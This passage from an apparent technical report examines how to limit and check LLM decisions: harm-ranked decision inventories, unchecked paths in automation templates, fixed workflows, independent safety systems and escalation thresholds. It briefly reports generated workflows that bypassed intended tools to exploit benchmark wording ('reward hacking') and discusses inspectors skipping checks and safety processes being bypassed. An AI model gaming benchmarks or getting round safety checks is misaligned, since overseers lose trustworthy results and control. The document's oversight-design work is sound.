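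A grid is quick to fill in but leaves much to judgement. Kandikatla and Radeljić assign credit approval to two forms of oversight. In one passage a person validates the system's output, and in the worked example a loan officer has full authority and can suspend the system. Their grid also rates whole systems, so a team would have to apply it to each decision separately to find out which ones need attention. The influence rating is also easy to get wrong. For example, a team could underrate the influence of a summary because a doctor makes the final choice.

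### An insurance approval, worked through

Pan and colleagues' survey included a system that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians. The following version is invented, and so are all its numbers.

A clinician wants to replace a patient's knee. The insurer will pay only if an X-ray shows severe arthritis, the patient has tried 12 weeks of physiotherapy in the past year, and pain still limits walking. An AI system finds the insurer's policy, searches the patient's record, and compares the two. It writes a one-page summary that recommends sending the request to the insurer now or waiting for more evidence. The clinician reads the summary and approves or changes the recommendation, and code carries out the clinician's decision. If the insurer has follow-up questions, the model answers them directly.

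The team measures harm in days of delayed treatment. A refused request takes 20 days to correct and send again. If the system wrongly advises waiting, the patient repeats a course of physiotherapy and loses 90 days. When a decision could be wrong in either direction, the table lists the longer delay. Nobody has measured the error rates yet, so the team assumes that the model gets each decision wrong 1% of the time, counting only errors that would change the result.

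| Model decision | Stage | Times made per 1,000 requests | Harm if wrong, and whether anyone can undo it | Who would notice, and when | Existing check | Errors missed | Days lost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to leave out of the summary | Analysing | 1,000 | 90 days, permanent | Perhaps the patient, weeks later | Clinician's memory of the case | 90% | 810 |
| Which records to retrieve | Gathering | 1,000 | 90 days, permanent | Perhaps the patient, weeks later | Clinician's memory of the case | 90% | 810 |
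| When to stop searching | Gathering | 1,000 | 90 days, permanent | Perhaps the patient, weeks later | Clinician's memory of the case | 90% | 810 |
| Whether the evidence meets each of the three criteria | Analysing | 3,000 | 90 days, permanent | Clinician, same day | Clinician reads each verdict beside the evidence for it | 20% | 540 |
| Whether to send the request or wait | Selecting | 1,000 | 90 days, permanent | Clinician, same day | Clinician's approval | 30% | 270 |
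| Which of the insurer's policies applies | Gathering | 1,000 | 20 days, clinic can resubmit | Insurer, on refusing the request | None | 100% | 200 |
| Whether to ask staff about an unclear record | Selecting | 100 | 90 days, permanent | Perhaps the patient, weeks later | Clinician's memory of the case | 90% | 81 |
| How to answer the insurer's questions | Acting | 300 | 20 days, but a false answer stays on file | Insurer, within days | None | 100% | 60 |
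| Whether the request is urgent | Selecting | 1,000 | 10 days, staff can change the label | Office staff, within two days | Staff look through the queue | 50% | 50 |
| Which procedure code to use | Analysing | 1,000 | 20 days, clinic can resubmit | Clinician, same day | Clinician sees the code on the form | 20% | 40 |

The figure for retrieving records is 810 days. At a 1% error rate, 1,000 decisions produce ten errors. The clinician misses nine of them, and each missed error accounts for 90 days.

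The recommendation to send or wait ranks fifth among this system's decisions, even though it looks like the main one, because the clinician reads it and has a fair chance of spotting a mistake. The top three, which account for about two thirds of the expected delay, all concern evidence that the clinician never sees. Suppose the patient had physiotherapy at another clinic, and the only proof is a scanned letter. If the model leaves the letter out of the summary, the physiotherapy requirement appears unmet and waiting looks sensible, so the clinician approves it. Officially a person made the decision, but nearly anyone relying on that summary would have decided the same way.

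*Planning for Mistakes* treats showing and ordering information as a less forceful way to use a model's output than prompting a person to act or acting automatically. It suggests that this may work well even when mistakes are common, because people make the final decision. That seems right for a music playlist, where a listener can search for a missing song, but a busy clinician with a long patient record may never learn that anything is missing.

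The ranking depends on guesses, some of which affect it more than others. If the model misjudged the criteria 2% of the time instead of 1%, that entry would account for 1,080 days of delay and move to the top, so the team should measure that error rate early. Ranking by days of delay leaves out the consequences of an unnecessary operation or of giving an insurer false information. The total also doesn't show that patients treated at several clinics would probably suffer most of the delay.

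### The counting problem

With this inventory, the team could remove the five decisions at the bottom of the table. If their replacements made no mistakes, this would halve the number of model decisions and save 431 days per 1,000 requests. The team could instead give the clinician a list of the documents the model did not open or did not use. If the list raised the clinician's catch rate for the top three decisions from 10% to 60%, it would save 1,350 days per 1,000 requests without removing any decisions.

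The number of decisions also depends partly on how someone writes the list. Combining "which records to retrieve" and "when to stop searching" into a single entry, "find the evidence", would reduce the count to nine. A developer could reduce it further by having one prompt read the record, judge the criteria and write the recommendation. Every old mistake would still be possible, though, and the clinician might lose the separate verdicts that make some of them visible. By contrast, MAKER, the system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, made a million tiny decisions and was safer than it would have been with a few large ones. If a regulator or customer asked companies to report how many decisions their AI makes, companies would have a reason to merge decisions.

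A team could instead count the unchecked paths from a model's output to an outside action. This count is harder to manipulate, because merging two prompts does not change whether a person or a rule checks what the model sends to the insurer. The example has one such path, since only the answers to the insurer's questions go out unchecked. But that decision ranks eighth by harm, and the count treats the clinician's approval as a full check even though the clinician misses 90% of the errors at the top of the table.

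Fault trees can be used to measure how many events must coincide to cause a failure. A *minimal cut set* is a set of events that together cause a failure, but would not if any one of them were removed. In the train example from *Planning for Mistakes*, a door can trap a passenger if someone is in the doorway, the camera system misses the person and the pressure sensor also fails, which makes a set of three. It can also trap a passenger if someone is in the doorway and an operator has overridden the safety system, which makes a set of two. In the insurance example, a wrong delay requires both a mistake by the model and a miss by the clinician, while a wrong answer to the insurer requires only one failure. Splitting "find the evidence" into two entries would add another set but would not change the size of the smallest one. This measure shows where a second safeguard is missing, but not how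 well an existing one works.

Weighting by harm takes the quality of the checks into account. If the error rates are measured, the result should not depend on how finely the team divides the list, because the parts of a decision share the errors of the whole. The division matters a great deal when the rates are assumed, as in the table, which gives every entry an error rate of 1%. Listing the search as two decisions instead of one therefore doubled its expected harm from 810 days to 1,620. People can also choose estimates that suit them. Caetano and colleagues warn that estimates of AI risk are very uncertain and that organisations have incentives to set them too low, a concern that came up in their discussions with risk and compliance professionals.

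The harm estimates are still the most useful of these measures for setting priorities inside a team, provided the team divides the decisions the same way before and after a change. Listing two decisions separately makes sense when different checks would catch their errors. An outside auditor has less reason to trust the estimates and may do better to start with the unchecked paths, which anyone with access to the code can verify.

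### Unchecked paths in public automations

Tang and colleagues did something close to this audit on a large scale. After removing duplicates and templates that did almost nothing, they had 6,003 public n8n templates that use an LLM. Their program started at each LLM step and followed the connections for up to six steps, looking for an action that could affect an outside service, such as sending an email or writing to a database. It then recorded whether a person, some other logic, or nothing came between the LLM step and the action.

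| What the program found between the LLM and an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, but no person | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Neither logic nor a person | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an outside action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| A person | 167 | 2.78% |
| No LLM step that the program could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

Of the 4,268 templates in which the LLM could reach an outside action, only about 4% had a person on any of the paths. That figure may still overstate how much people check, because each template received a single label, and one path with an approval step put the whole template in the "person" row, even if five other paths had none. The 26.52% is likewise a minimum for templates with at least one direct path, since some templates in the other rows may also have one.

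"Logic" is also a much weaker category than it sounds, because it includes steps that only convert the model's text into another format as well as rules that could stop a bad output. The invoice tracker has more logic than most, but a well-formed, wrong total could still get through. Tang and colleagues also looked for error handling, but could link it to an LLM's output in only 684 templates. Most of it consisted of settings to retry a failed step or continue after it fails, which don't catch a wrong answer in the right format.

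The study could also overstate how often templates act without human review, because its program recognised a person only from explicit signs, such as an approval step or the phrase "wait for approval". For example, one template sorts incoming Gmail messages and saves the model's replies as drafts, which somebody still has to send. The program could easily treat saving the draft as an outside action and miss the person who checks it outside n8n. The researchers inspected 200 templates by hand and judged that the program had traced the paths correctly, but they give no error rate for this part of the study.

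The sample consists of templates that people chose to share, and many are probably demonstrations or tutorials. A company that adopts one may add its own approval step. The files also don't record what happened when anyone ran them. The results therefore show how people design automations for others to copy, but not how often a wrong output reached a customer or a database.

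## Moving decisions from the model into code

Once a team has ranked the decisions its model makes, it can ask how much of each one the model needs to make. In the insurance example from the previous section, where a model prepares a clinic's request for a knee replacement, the answers range from "none of it" to "all of it".

### The options, from most to least restrictive

The team can remove a step altogether. The insurance system's model decides which records to retrieve and when to stop searching, and a mistake in either decision can make it miss the letter proving that the patient had physiotherapy. If the patient's record is short enough for the model to read in full, the model doesn't have to make either decision, and the team has no search to test or check. However, the model may still overlook the letter when it reads 500 pages at once.

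If every step is necessary, the team can fix the order of the steps in code. The program then looks up the policy, searches the record and judges each criterion in the same order every time, so the model can't skip the search or stop early. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests adding gates between the steps, where a program or another model checks each result before the next step uses it. But the programmer has to know the right steps and their order beforehand. If one insurer's policy refers to a second document and the program has no step for fetching it, the program will continue without that document.

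A rule or calculation can replace some decisions. The patient's plan number determines which policy applies, so a database lookup can find the policy. Once the system has the dates of the physiotherapy sessions, code can count the weeks. A rule always gives the same answer for the same input, and a team can run it on thousands of old cases in a few seconds.

Programmers can have a model write some of the rules. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) had a strong coding model write ordinary functions to replace individual LLM calls, using recorded inputs and outputs as examples. Each function could return no answer, in which case the system made the original LLM call. The researchers kept a function only if it rarely gave wrong answers on held-out cases. With Claude Opus 4.6 writing the code, functions replaced 12 LLM calls across 7 of the 13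 tasks tested.

If a rule would handle some cases and leave the rest to the model, the team should compare the two only on the cases the rule would take over. Rules usually cover the plainest cases, where the model may also make fewer mistakes, so comparing a rule with the model's overall error rate can make the rule look better than it is. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets ten wrong, and a rule can handle 600 of them with an error rate of 0.5%, half the model's overall rate. If the model made only two of its ten mistakes on those 600 cases, the rule would make three there, and the total would rise from ten to eleven.

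When nobody can state the rule, a small model trained on past decisions may be able to make the decision. Such a model can only return labels it has learned, needs little compute, and has an error rate that a team can easily measure. Customs offices, for example, need a code for every product to calculate the duty. Researchers working with the Korea Customs Service built a classifier whose top three suggestions included the right code 93.9% of the time across 925 difficult categories. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites that result but notes that such classifiers do best on products similar to those in their training data and don't work through the legal rules. It also cites a study in which LLMs handled abbreviated or incomplete descriptions much better than small classifiers did.

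A team that needs an LLM's reading ability can still limit the model to a fixed list of answers. For each of the insurer's criteria, the model could answer only "met", "not met" or "unclear". (Decision2Care, an agent described in the next section, consists of choices like these.) A fixed list prevents invented answers. This matters in customs work, where Zhang and colleagues report that LLMs readily make up codes that look valid but don't exist. The model can still choose the wrong entry, and it has to guess if the list has no option such as "unclear".

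The least restrictive option is to let the model work freely and check what it produces, so safety depends entirely on what share of the bad outputs the check catches. This suits jobs where a good answer is hard to produce but easy to check, such as writing a function that has to pass a set of tests. It works less well for the insurance system's replies to the insurer, because a program could confirm that every date in a draft reply appears in the patient's record, but not that the reply gives a fair picture of the patient's condition.

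### Who decides whether to check

A model should not decide whether its own work is checked, because a model that is wrong but confident has no reason to request a check.

In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to write programs that predict how much stress brain tissue, rubber and pig skin develop when stretched or squeezed. Each program had to obey nine physical constraints. For example, it could not create energy from nothing, and its predictions could not change when the whole sample was rotated. After code confirmed that every program ran and could fit the data, the researchers used numerical tests to check whether the programs obeyed the physics. When the LLM worked alone, 10% of the programs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 53% of those by Kimi K2.5 failed these tests.

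Tacke and colleagues next added an inspector, a second agent running on the same model, which read each program and sent it back if it seemed to break a constraint. Of the programs the inspector approved, 95% were valid for Opus and 60% for Kimi. However, 97% of the sampled programs that the Opus inspector rejected were also valid.

In a third version, the inspector could run the numerical tests itself, but its instructions said to do so only when it was unsure. Kimi rose to 83%. Opus fell from 95% without the tests to 93%, a difference of only two or three programs out of about 120, which may be chance. The researchers found that in a handful of cases Opus had been wrongly confident about a constraint and skipped the test for it. Running the tests every time would have caught all the invalid programs that still got through, 7% for Opus and 17% for Kimi, because what made them invalid was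 failing those tests. The researchers left the choice to the inspector because they wanted to measure its judgement, but a team building a working system has no such reason to do so.

Optional checks can be much weaker than they look. Suppose a check catches 90% of the errors in the cases it receives, but the model submits only the cases it rates as uncertain, which contain 40% of its errors. The system then catches only 36% of all errors. Code can instead trigger the check in every case, or use a condition that the model can't influence, such as the size of a payment or a random draw.

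### Fixed workflows and agents on the same tasks

The broadest direct comparison of workflows and agents is by Kumar and colleagues, most of whom work or study at Carnegie Mellon University. Over about six weeks, each of them built and tuned systems for one to three of the study's 19 tasks, which covered fields including finance, medicine, planning and maths. Every system used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

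For each task, the researchers wrote a fixed Python workflow that called ordinary tools and "pseudo-tools", which look like functions but pass a limited piece of text to the LLM. They also gave the same tools and pseudo-tools to an agent. As a baseline, the model answered each task in a single call with no tools. The table shows the tasks with the largest gaps in each direction, two tasks that need real tools, and the average.

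| Task | Workflow: share correct | Agent: share correct | Single call: share correct | Workflow: cost per 100 cases | Agent: cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company finances | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| Applying tax rules | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| Working with patient records | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | $0.64 | $0.65 |
| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 | $4.75 | $7.03 |
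| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Questions about a small table | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | $0.21 | $0.54 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | $0.70 | $1.66 |

The workflow scored higher on 12 tasks and the agent on seven. The workflow led by as much as 0.43, and the agent by no more than 0.09. The agent also cost more on every task, and its tool calls often failed because it wrote them incorrectly.

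The comparison favours the workflows, however, because the researchers tuned them by hand while the agent had a default prompt. When the researchers tuned the prompts for the single call, its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, a larger gain than the workflows' lead over the agent. Much of that gain came from prompts that suggested a procedure to follow, so tuning a prompt and designing a workflow overlap. Two tasks, company finances and tax, account for about half of the workflows' lead. The paper also gives two scores, 0.62 and 0.48, for what it presents as the same agent result on a murder-mystery task, and doesn't explain the gap. The difference in cost is much better supported than the difference in accuracy.

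For three of the tasks, the best design ran without a model. Kumar and colleagues had strong models write new workflows, and some of these were pure Python that used text-matching to read the question and a search to find the answer. These workflows scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on planning trips, scheduling meetings and applying basketball's salary rules, where the hand-built workflows had scored between 0.21 and 0.61. The researchers call this "reward hacking" because the code bypassed the tools they had meant it to use. It also relied on the regular wording of benchmark questions, and real customers don't word their questions so regularly. Still, a team should find out whether ordinary code can do the job before it compares ways of using a model.

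Part of a workflow's advantage may come from what its programmer knows, and a prompt can carry some of that knowledge too. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Milsom (2025) varied an agent's instructions but left it in control. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did each of 12 tasks for a simulated wealth-management office twice, once from a short brief and once from a detailed one. In one task, it had to compare a trust's beneficiaries as listed in the client database with those named in the trust deed. The short brief named the files and requested a list of discrepancies. The detailed brief also listed five steps and included instructions to use the local copies, add a column showing the difference, and upload the result.

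With the short briefs, the agent passed 24 of 49 checkpoints (49.0%) and fully completed two tasks. With the detailed briefs, it passed 34 (69.4%) and completed four, at a slightly lower average cost. Milsom calls the short briefs high-autonomy and the detailed ones low-autonomy, but the detailed briefs also contained more information, and in many of the failures they prevented, the agent hadn't reached the right files. The test therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from less freedom and how much from better directions. The detailed briefs made no difference on three tasks that required coordinating and sending messages through other software, where the agent passed about 35% of checkpoints with either kind of brief.

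### Finding where a workflow goes wrong

A fixed order makes errors easier to trace, as the customs system by Zhang and colleagues shows. Countries share a system of product codes in which the first four digits give a heading and the next two a subheading. Legal notes settle which heading takes priority when several could apply. The workflow has six stages:

1. An LLM extracts the product's material, form and function from its description.
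2. A search finds about 40 possible headings.
3. An LLM cuts these to about ten by reading the headings alone.
4. An LLM reads the legal notes for the remaining headings and keeps three.
5. An LLM picks the six-digit code, using the notes for subheadings.
6. An LLM ranks the three best codes and quotes the notes that bear on each.

On 632 products from an online marketplace, the system's first choice matched the benchmark's heading for 75.0% of products and the full six-digit code for 64.2%. Since every product passes through the same stages, the researchers could find where each of the 158 wrong headings arose. The search missed the right heading in 35 cases. In 102 cases, the fourth stage kept the right heading but ranked another above it, so better ranking would help far more than a better search.

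A model can be given a rule at the right moment and still not apply it. Plastic filament for 3D printers belongs under a heading for filaments, because the notes for plastics put an item's form ahead of its material. The paper uses this product to explain why the fourth stage has to load the notes, but the finished system still classified the filament by its material.

The benchmark also contains mistakes. An expert in customs classification, working from an LLM's initial assessment, reviewed all 226 products on which the system and the benchmark disagreed about the six-digit code. The expert found the system's code better supported in 96 cases and the benchmark's in 34, and judged another 83 arguable. The other 13 had faulty data. The paper reports that counting the 96 and the 13 in the system's favour gives an accuracy of 85.8%, but its own counts give 81.5%. Even that may be too high,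 because nobody reviewed the products on which the system and the benchmark agreed, and both could be wrong about some of them. The results show that a fixed workflow can do the job reasonably well, but they don't show whether it does better than an agent, because the researchers didn't run one under the same conditions.

### Letting an agent find the procedure

A team that doesn't yet know the right order of steps can let an agent look for it and then record what worked. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that does this for faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud network. An agent investigates each new kind of fault and needs a person's approval for any change. When the agent succeeds, software extracts the sequence of tool calls and the conditions for each branch, and turns them into a template for the next fault of that kind.

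The template can then become code in two stages. It first becomes a hybrid, with fixed steps and an LLM that only interprets information. This requires at least ten successful runs with no safety violations, with at least 90% of runs following the same sequence of actions and no recent runs in which a person had to overrule the agent. The hybrid becomes pure code after at least 50 successful runs in which the LLM's classifications were at least 99% consistent, and after a person has reviewed the final logic. If a procedure later fails, breaks a safety rule or does worse on its tests, the system automatically moves it back towards agent control. For example, when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, one coded procedure could no longer read it. The system brought the LLM back to handle the new format, then restored the coded version after a series of clean runs.

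At launch, agents handled nearly every incident. Eight months later, pure code handled about 45% and hybrids about 30%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. These figures come from one organisation's account of its own system, with no comparison group. Malik acknowledges that the method saves less where most faults are new.

He also argues that each move makes the system safer, because code is easier to reproduce and to verify in advance. That is true if the procedure is correct, but the thresholds mostly measure consistency, and a procedure can be consistently wrong. Ten successes are also weak evidence, since a procedure that fails one time in five would still succeed ten times in a row about 11% of the time. The firmware change was a lucky case because the code failed visibly. If the new format had only swapped two columns, the procedure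 might have kept making bad repairs until somebody noticed.

Other researchers are automating the search for good workflows. *FlowScout* (2026) generates candidate workflows, runs them and uses the results to find better ones. It reports that the finished workflows also work with models and tools other than those used to create them.

### Do better models make fixed workflows obsolete?

Most of these comparisons use models that newer ones now outperform, and people disagree about whether fixing the order of steps will remain worthwhile as models improve.

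Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a model running a process can always take a wrong step, because it chooses each step by sampling from a range of possible outputs. A better model makes errors less likely, but the remaining risk still adds up over a long run. Their example is a program that fetches eight web pages and summarises each one. A model running this process may fetch one page twice, miss another, or stop early, whereas a three-line loop in code visits each page exactly once. Similarly, a coding agent whose prompt tells it to run the tests before every commit will probably do so, but a program that rejects untested commits enforces the rule. Qi and colleagues say that when a prompt contains many rules, procedural ones like this tend to be the first that agents stop following.

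They are right that sampling can't provide a guarantee, but the loop guarantees only that the program visits eight pages. The summaries may still be inaccurate. A model's error rate may also be low enough without being zero, as it was when MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi. Their design still leaves many decisions to the model, which can choose between branches or call for more work within limits set in code. They also accept that exploratory work with no known structure may go better with a model in charge.

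To support the argument, they report results on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen. Their system used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from 2026, inside a loop written in code. With a limit of 15 steps, it completed 93.5% of browser tasks, 80.0% of tasks spanning several applications and all of the operating-system tasks. On the public leaderboard, the same model on its own scored 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7% with up to 100 steps. The differences are large, but the researchers chose the three areas, built their system for them, and took the other scores from the leaderboard instead of running the rival systems themselves.

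One argument against fixed workflows is that they hold the model to the programmer's idea of how to do the job, even when the model has a better one. Software repair is the usual example. In 2024, a pipeline called Agentless fixed bugs in three set stages: locating the fault, writing a repair and testing it. It outperformed agents that planned their own work, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still cites it as evidence for fixed workflows. But stronger agents followed. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the software around coding agents, cites a score of about 74% for mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a loop and a command line.

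The models improved along with the agents during this period, so their effects are hard to separate. A fair test would also run the old pipeline with the new model. The bugs and their fixes are public, so models may have been trained on some of them.

An agent can outperform a workflow even when both use the same model. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) tested ways of getting an LLM to reproduce the results of published studies. Qwen3-Coder consistently succeeded more often inside an agent than in a workflow of separate prompts, even when the prompts included the full context. The paper attributes much of the gap to the agent's greater ability to interact with the code as it runs. An agent can respond to the error messages it sees, including those a programmer couldn't have planned for.

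*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) suggests that the benefit of added structure depends on how good the model already is. Strong models built supporting software and instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from 2026. All 72 versions did better than the small model alone. The average gain was 0.275, and the best version scored 0.912 on the same scale. But the paper concludes that a stronger model has fewer errors to correct, and that poorly chosen structure can make it worse at things it already does well.

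The design around a strong model still matters, however. On CORE-Bench, another test of reproducing research, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could each solve every task in at least one of the designs tried, but no single design solved them all. *ReCreate* (2026) reports that one model solved 184 software issues in at least one of five designs, but only 147 of them in the best design and 52 in all five. These results mostly compare one agent with another. None of these studies put equal effort into tuning a fixed workflow and an agent for a leading model of late 2026.

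The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of constraint. Code that sets which file a model opens first makes up for the model's poor judgement, and it becomes a hindrance once that judgement improves. Whenever a team changes models, it can test this by removing the constraint and measuring the result. Code that requires approval before a payment limits the damage from a mistake, which a benchmark that counts solved tasks does not measure. *Harness Engineering* acknowledges that a real system may need more structure than a benchmark suggests, and it lists safety requirements among the reasons.

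The harm formula shows when a safety check stops being worthwhile. In the earlier example, the model wrongly released a £500 payment 1% of the time, and a check that caught 90% of those errors saved £4.50 per run. If a better model makes the mistake only 0.1% of the time, the same check saves 45p, so a clerk who costs £1 per case is no longer good value. A rule in code costs almost nothing to run, so it is still worth having unless it blocks legitimate payments too often.

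### Keeping safety functions outside the model

Some protections have to work even when everything the model controls has gone wrong. Chemical plants and power stations have long had separate control and safety systems, so that one fault can't disable both. The control system keeps temperature and pressure in their normal range. The safety system, which has its own sensors and valves, shuts the plant down if the pressure passes a fixed limit. An AI model that adjusts only the control system can waste energy or force an unnecessary shutdown, but it can't stop the safety system from shutting the plant down when the limit is passed.

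In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The risks it lists include process models drifting over time and safety processes being bypassed.

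A separate safety system helps with both drift and bypasses. Drift can happen without any part breaking, for instance when a pump has worn down since the model learned how it behaved. A fixed pressure limit still works then, because it doesn't depend on what the model learned. Preventing a bypass also requires permissions that give the model no way to raise the limit, change the sensor's reading or switch off the shutdown.

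The refund shop can use the same arrangement. Its payment service could refuse any second refund on the same order and any refund above £200 that a clerk hasn't approved, and the agent's login could not change either rule. Writing "never refund more than £200" in the prompt would leave the model to apply the limit. Putting the limit in a file that the agent can edit would be only slightly better.

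The two systems also need separate information. Suppose the payment service checks for a second refund using the order number the model extracted from the customer's message. If the model gets the number wrong, both systems will look up the wrong order. The service should instead use its own records to match the refund to the original card payment.

This kind of protection works only if someone can define the danger in advance as something a machine can measure. Pressure and refund amounts are easy to measure. In the insurance system, the worst mistake is to leave a relevant letter out of a summary. No fixed limit will detect that, so someone who can recognise the omission has to look at the case.

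## Choosing which cases go to a person

A clinic can't pay somebody to recheck every patient's record for omissions. One compromise is *escalation*, in which the system handles the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a person. In the simplest version, the model gives each answer a confidence score, and code escalates every case below a threshold. Some medical screening programmes sort cases this way, as a later section describes.

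*Coverage* is the share of cases the system keeps, and the *kept error rate* is the share of those that it gets wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, as long as wrong answers tend to get low scores, also lowers the kept error rate. A vendor can reach almost any accuracy by keeping few enough cases, so a claim such as "99% accurate on the cases it handles" means little without the coverage.

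### The break-even point

Where to put the threshold depends on what an error costs and what a review costs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* traces the basic rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. Suppose the model's answer is wrong with probability e, an error costs h, a review costs v, and the reviewer is always right. Accepting the answer costs e × h on average, and reviewing it costs v. A review is therefore worthwhile when

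e > v / h

If a clerk's review costs £1 and a wrong refund costs £50, the clerk should see every case with more than a 2% chance of error.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and the rule changes with how they work. If the clerk decides each case afresh and gets a share r of them wrong, a review costs v + r × h, and the break-even point rises to

e > r + v / h

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a break-even point for sending cases to a clerk. If the clerk is wrong 1% of the time and a review costs 2% as much as an error, the clerk should see only cases where the model has more than a 3% chance of error. Where the model's chance of error is below 1%, the clerk would make the results worse, even working for free. If the clerk instead reads the model's answer and catches a share c of its errors, without spoiling any correct answers, the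 break-even point is v / (c × h), where v is the cost of a review and h is the cost of an error. At a catch rate of 50%, that is 4%.

The threshold should depend on how much an error costs. For the clerk who is wrong 1% of the time, the break-even point is 1.2% when an error costs £500 and 6% when it costs £20. A form with several fields may therefore need a separate threshold for each field.

One of the two possible mistakes in a decision can also do more harm than the other. Suppose that refusing a refund the shop owes costs £100 in lost business, paying one it doesn't owe costs £50, and a thorough review by the clerk costs £5. If the chance that the shop owes the refund is s, an automatic refusal costs £100 × s on average and an automatic payment costs £50 × (1 − s). Code should refuse the refund when s is below 5%, pay it when s is above 90%, and send everything in between to the clerk.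 If a review cost more than about £33, code should decide every case. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves the general result, assuming accurate probabilities and a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

These rules assume that the shop can have the clerk review as many cases as it wants. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that if the clerk has time for only 50 a day, the shop should choose the 50 whose review has the largest expected saving. If the cases are ranked by that saving, each additional review is expected to save no more than the one before.

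### Decision2Care

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested escalation on Decision2Care, an agent that diagnoses emergency patients from their hospital records. The agent works entirely through *typed choices*, which are questions the model can answer only by picking from a fixed list. The model returns a probability for every option and writes no text.

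In each round, the model chooses whether to gather more evidence or give a final diagnosis. Evidence can come from sources such as an examination, laboratory tests or a scan. A controller, which is ordinary code, carries out the option the model gives the highest probability. The model also answers yes/no questions to settle the details. For example, the controller orders a blood test if the model gives at least a 0.5 probability that the patient needs it now. To make the diagnosis, the model works down the standard international list of diseases, from chapter to exact code.

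One patient had abdominal pain shortly after having the gallbladder removed. From the history alone, the model gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder. It gave the correct diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung, only 0.05. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan, so a reviewer can see which result changed the answer.

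Bao and colleagues ran Decision2Care on 546 past admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. They compared it with MIRA-v2 running on three LLMs. MIRA-v2 is an agent that reasons and requests tests in free text.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Median time per case | Cost of one run on all 546 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | $1.31 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 seconds | $20.50 |
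| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 seconds | $69.10 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 seconds | $79.70 |

Two of the three free-text agents were more accurate than Decision2Care, and the best of them was correct for about 28 more patients. More than half of that gap came from inflamed gallbladders, which Decision2Care often recorded as gallstones without inflammation. Decision2Care also had an advantage in the comparison because it received the written history directly, which in 164 cases included information about what had happened in the emergency department. MIRA-v2 had to question a simulated patient, whose instructions limited how much of that information it could reveal.

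The study is retrospective, so the agent could see only the results of tests that doctors had ordered. When the agent requested an MRI scan, the record contained a report just 15% of the time. Nobody knows what the missing tests would have shown, or whether any patient would have done better with the agent's help.

Decision2Care answers a mean of 233 typed questions per case, but it must choose each answer from a list, and it logs every question with the evidence and probabilities behind it. A simple count of model decisions would miss these safeguards and make the system look dangerous. Researchers can also remove a result and run the diagnosis again. When Bao and colleagues removed two pancreatic enzyme results from the 37 pancreatitis cases that had them, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points. Removing any other kind of evidence from the pancreatitis cases made no difference. The log doesn't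 stop an error as it happens, and every decision in a case is still autonomous unless somebody reviews the case.

The method can also recommend treatment. Among patients whom all the systems had diagnosed correctly, an LLM judged that 88.2% of Decision2Care's drug decisions followed guidelines, compared with 81.4% for the care doctors recorded on the first day.

### What the threshold keeps and passes on

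After each diagnosis, the controller asks the model for the probability that the diagnosis is right, and uses the answer as the confidence score. Bao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.70 to keep about half the cases. In the run they analysed, 71 of the 546 diagnoses were wrong. Their published counts can be divided into four groups:

| Group, from most to least confident | Cases | Wrong | Share wrong | Coverage if the system keeps this group and those above | Kept error rate |
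|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.80 or more | 148 | 1 | 0.7% | 27.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 121 | 3 | 2.5% | 49.3% | 1.5% |
| Below 0.70, but in the top 70% of cases | 113 | 15 | 13.3% | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| The remaining 30% | 164 | 52 | 31.7% | 100% | 13.0% |

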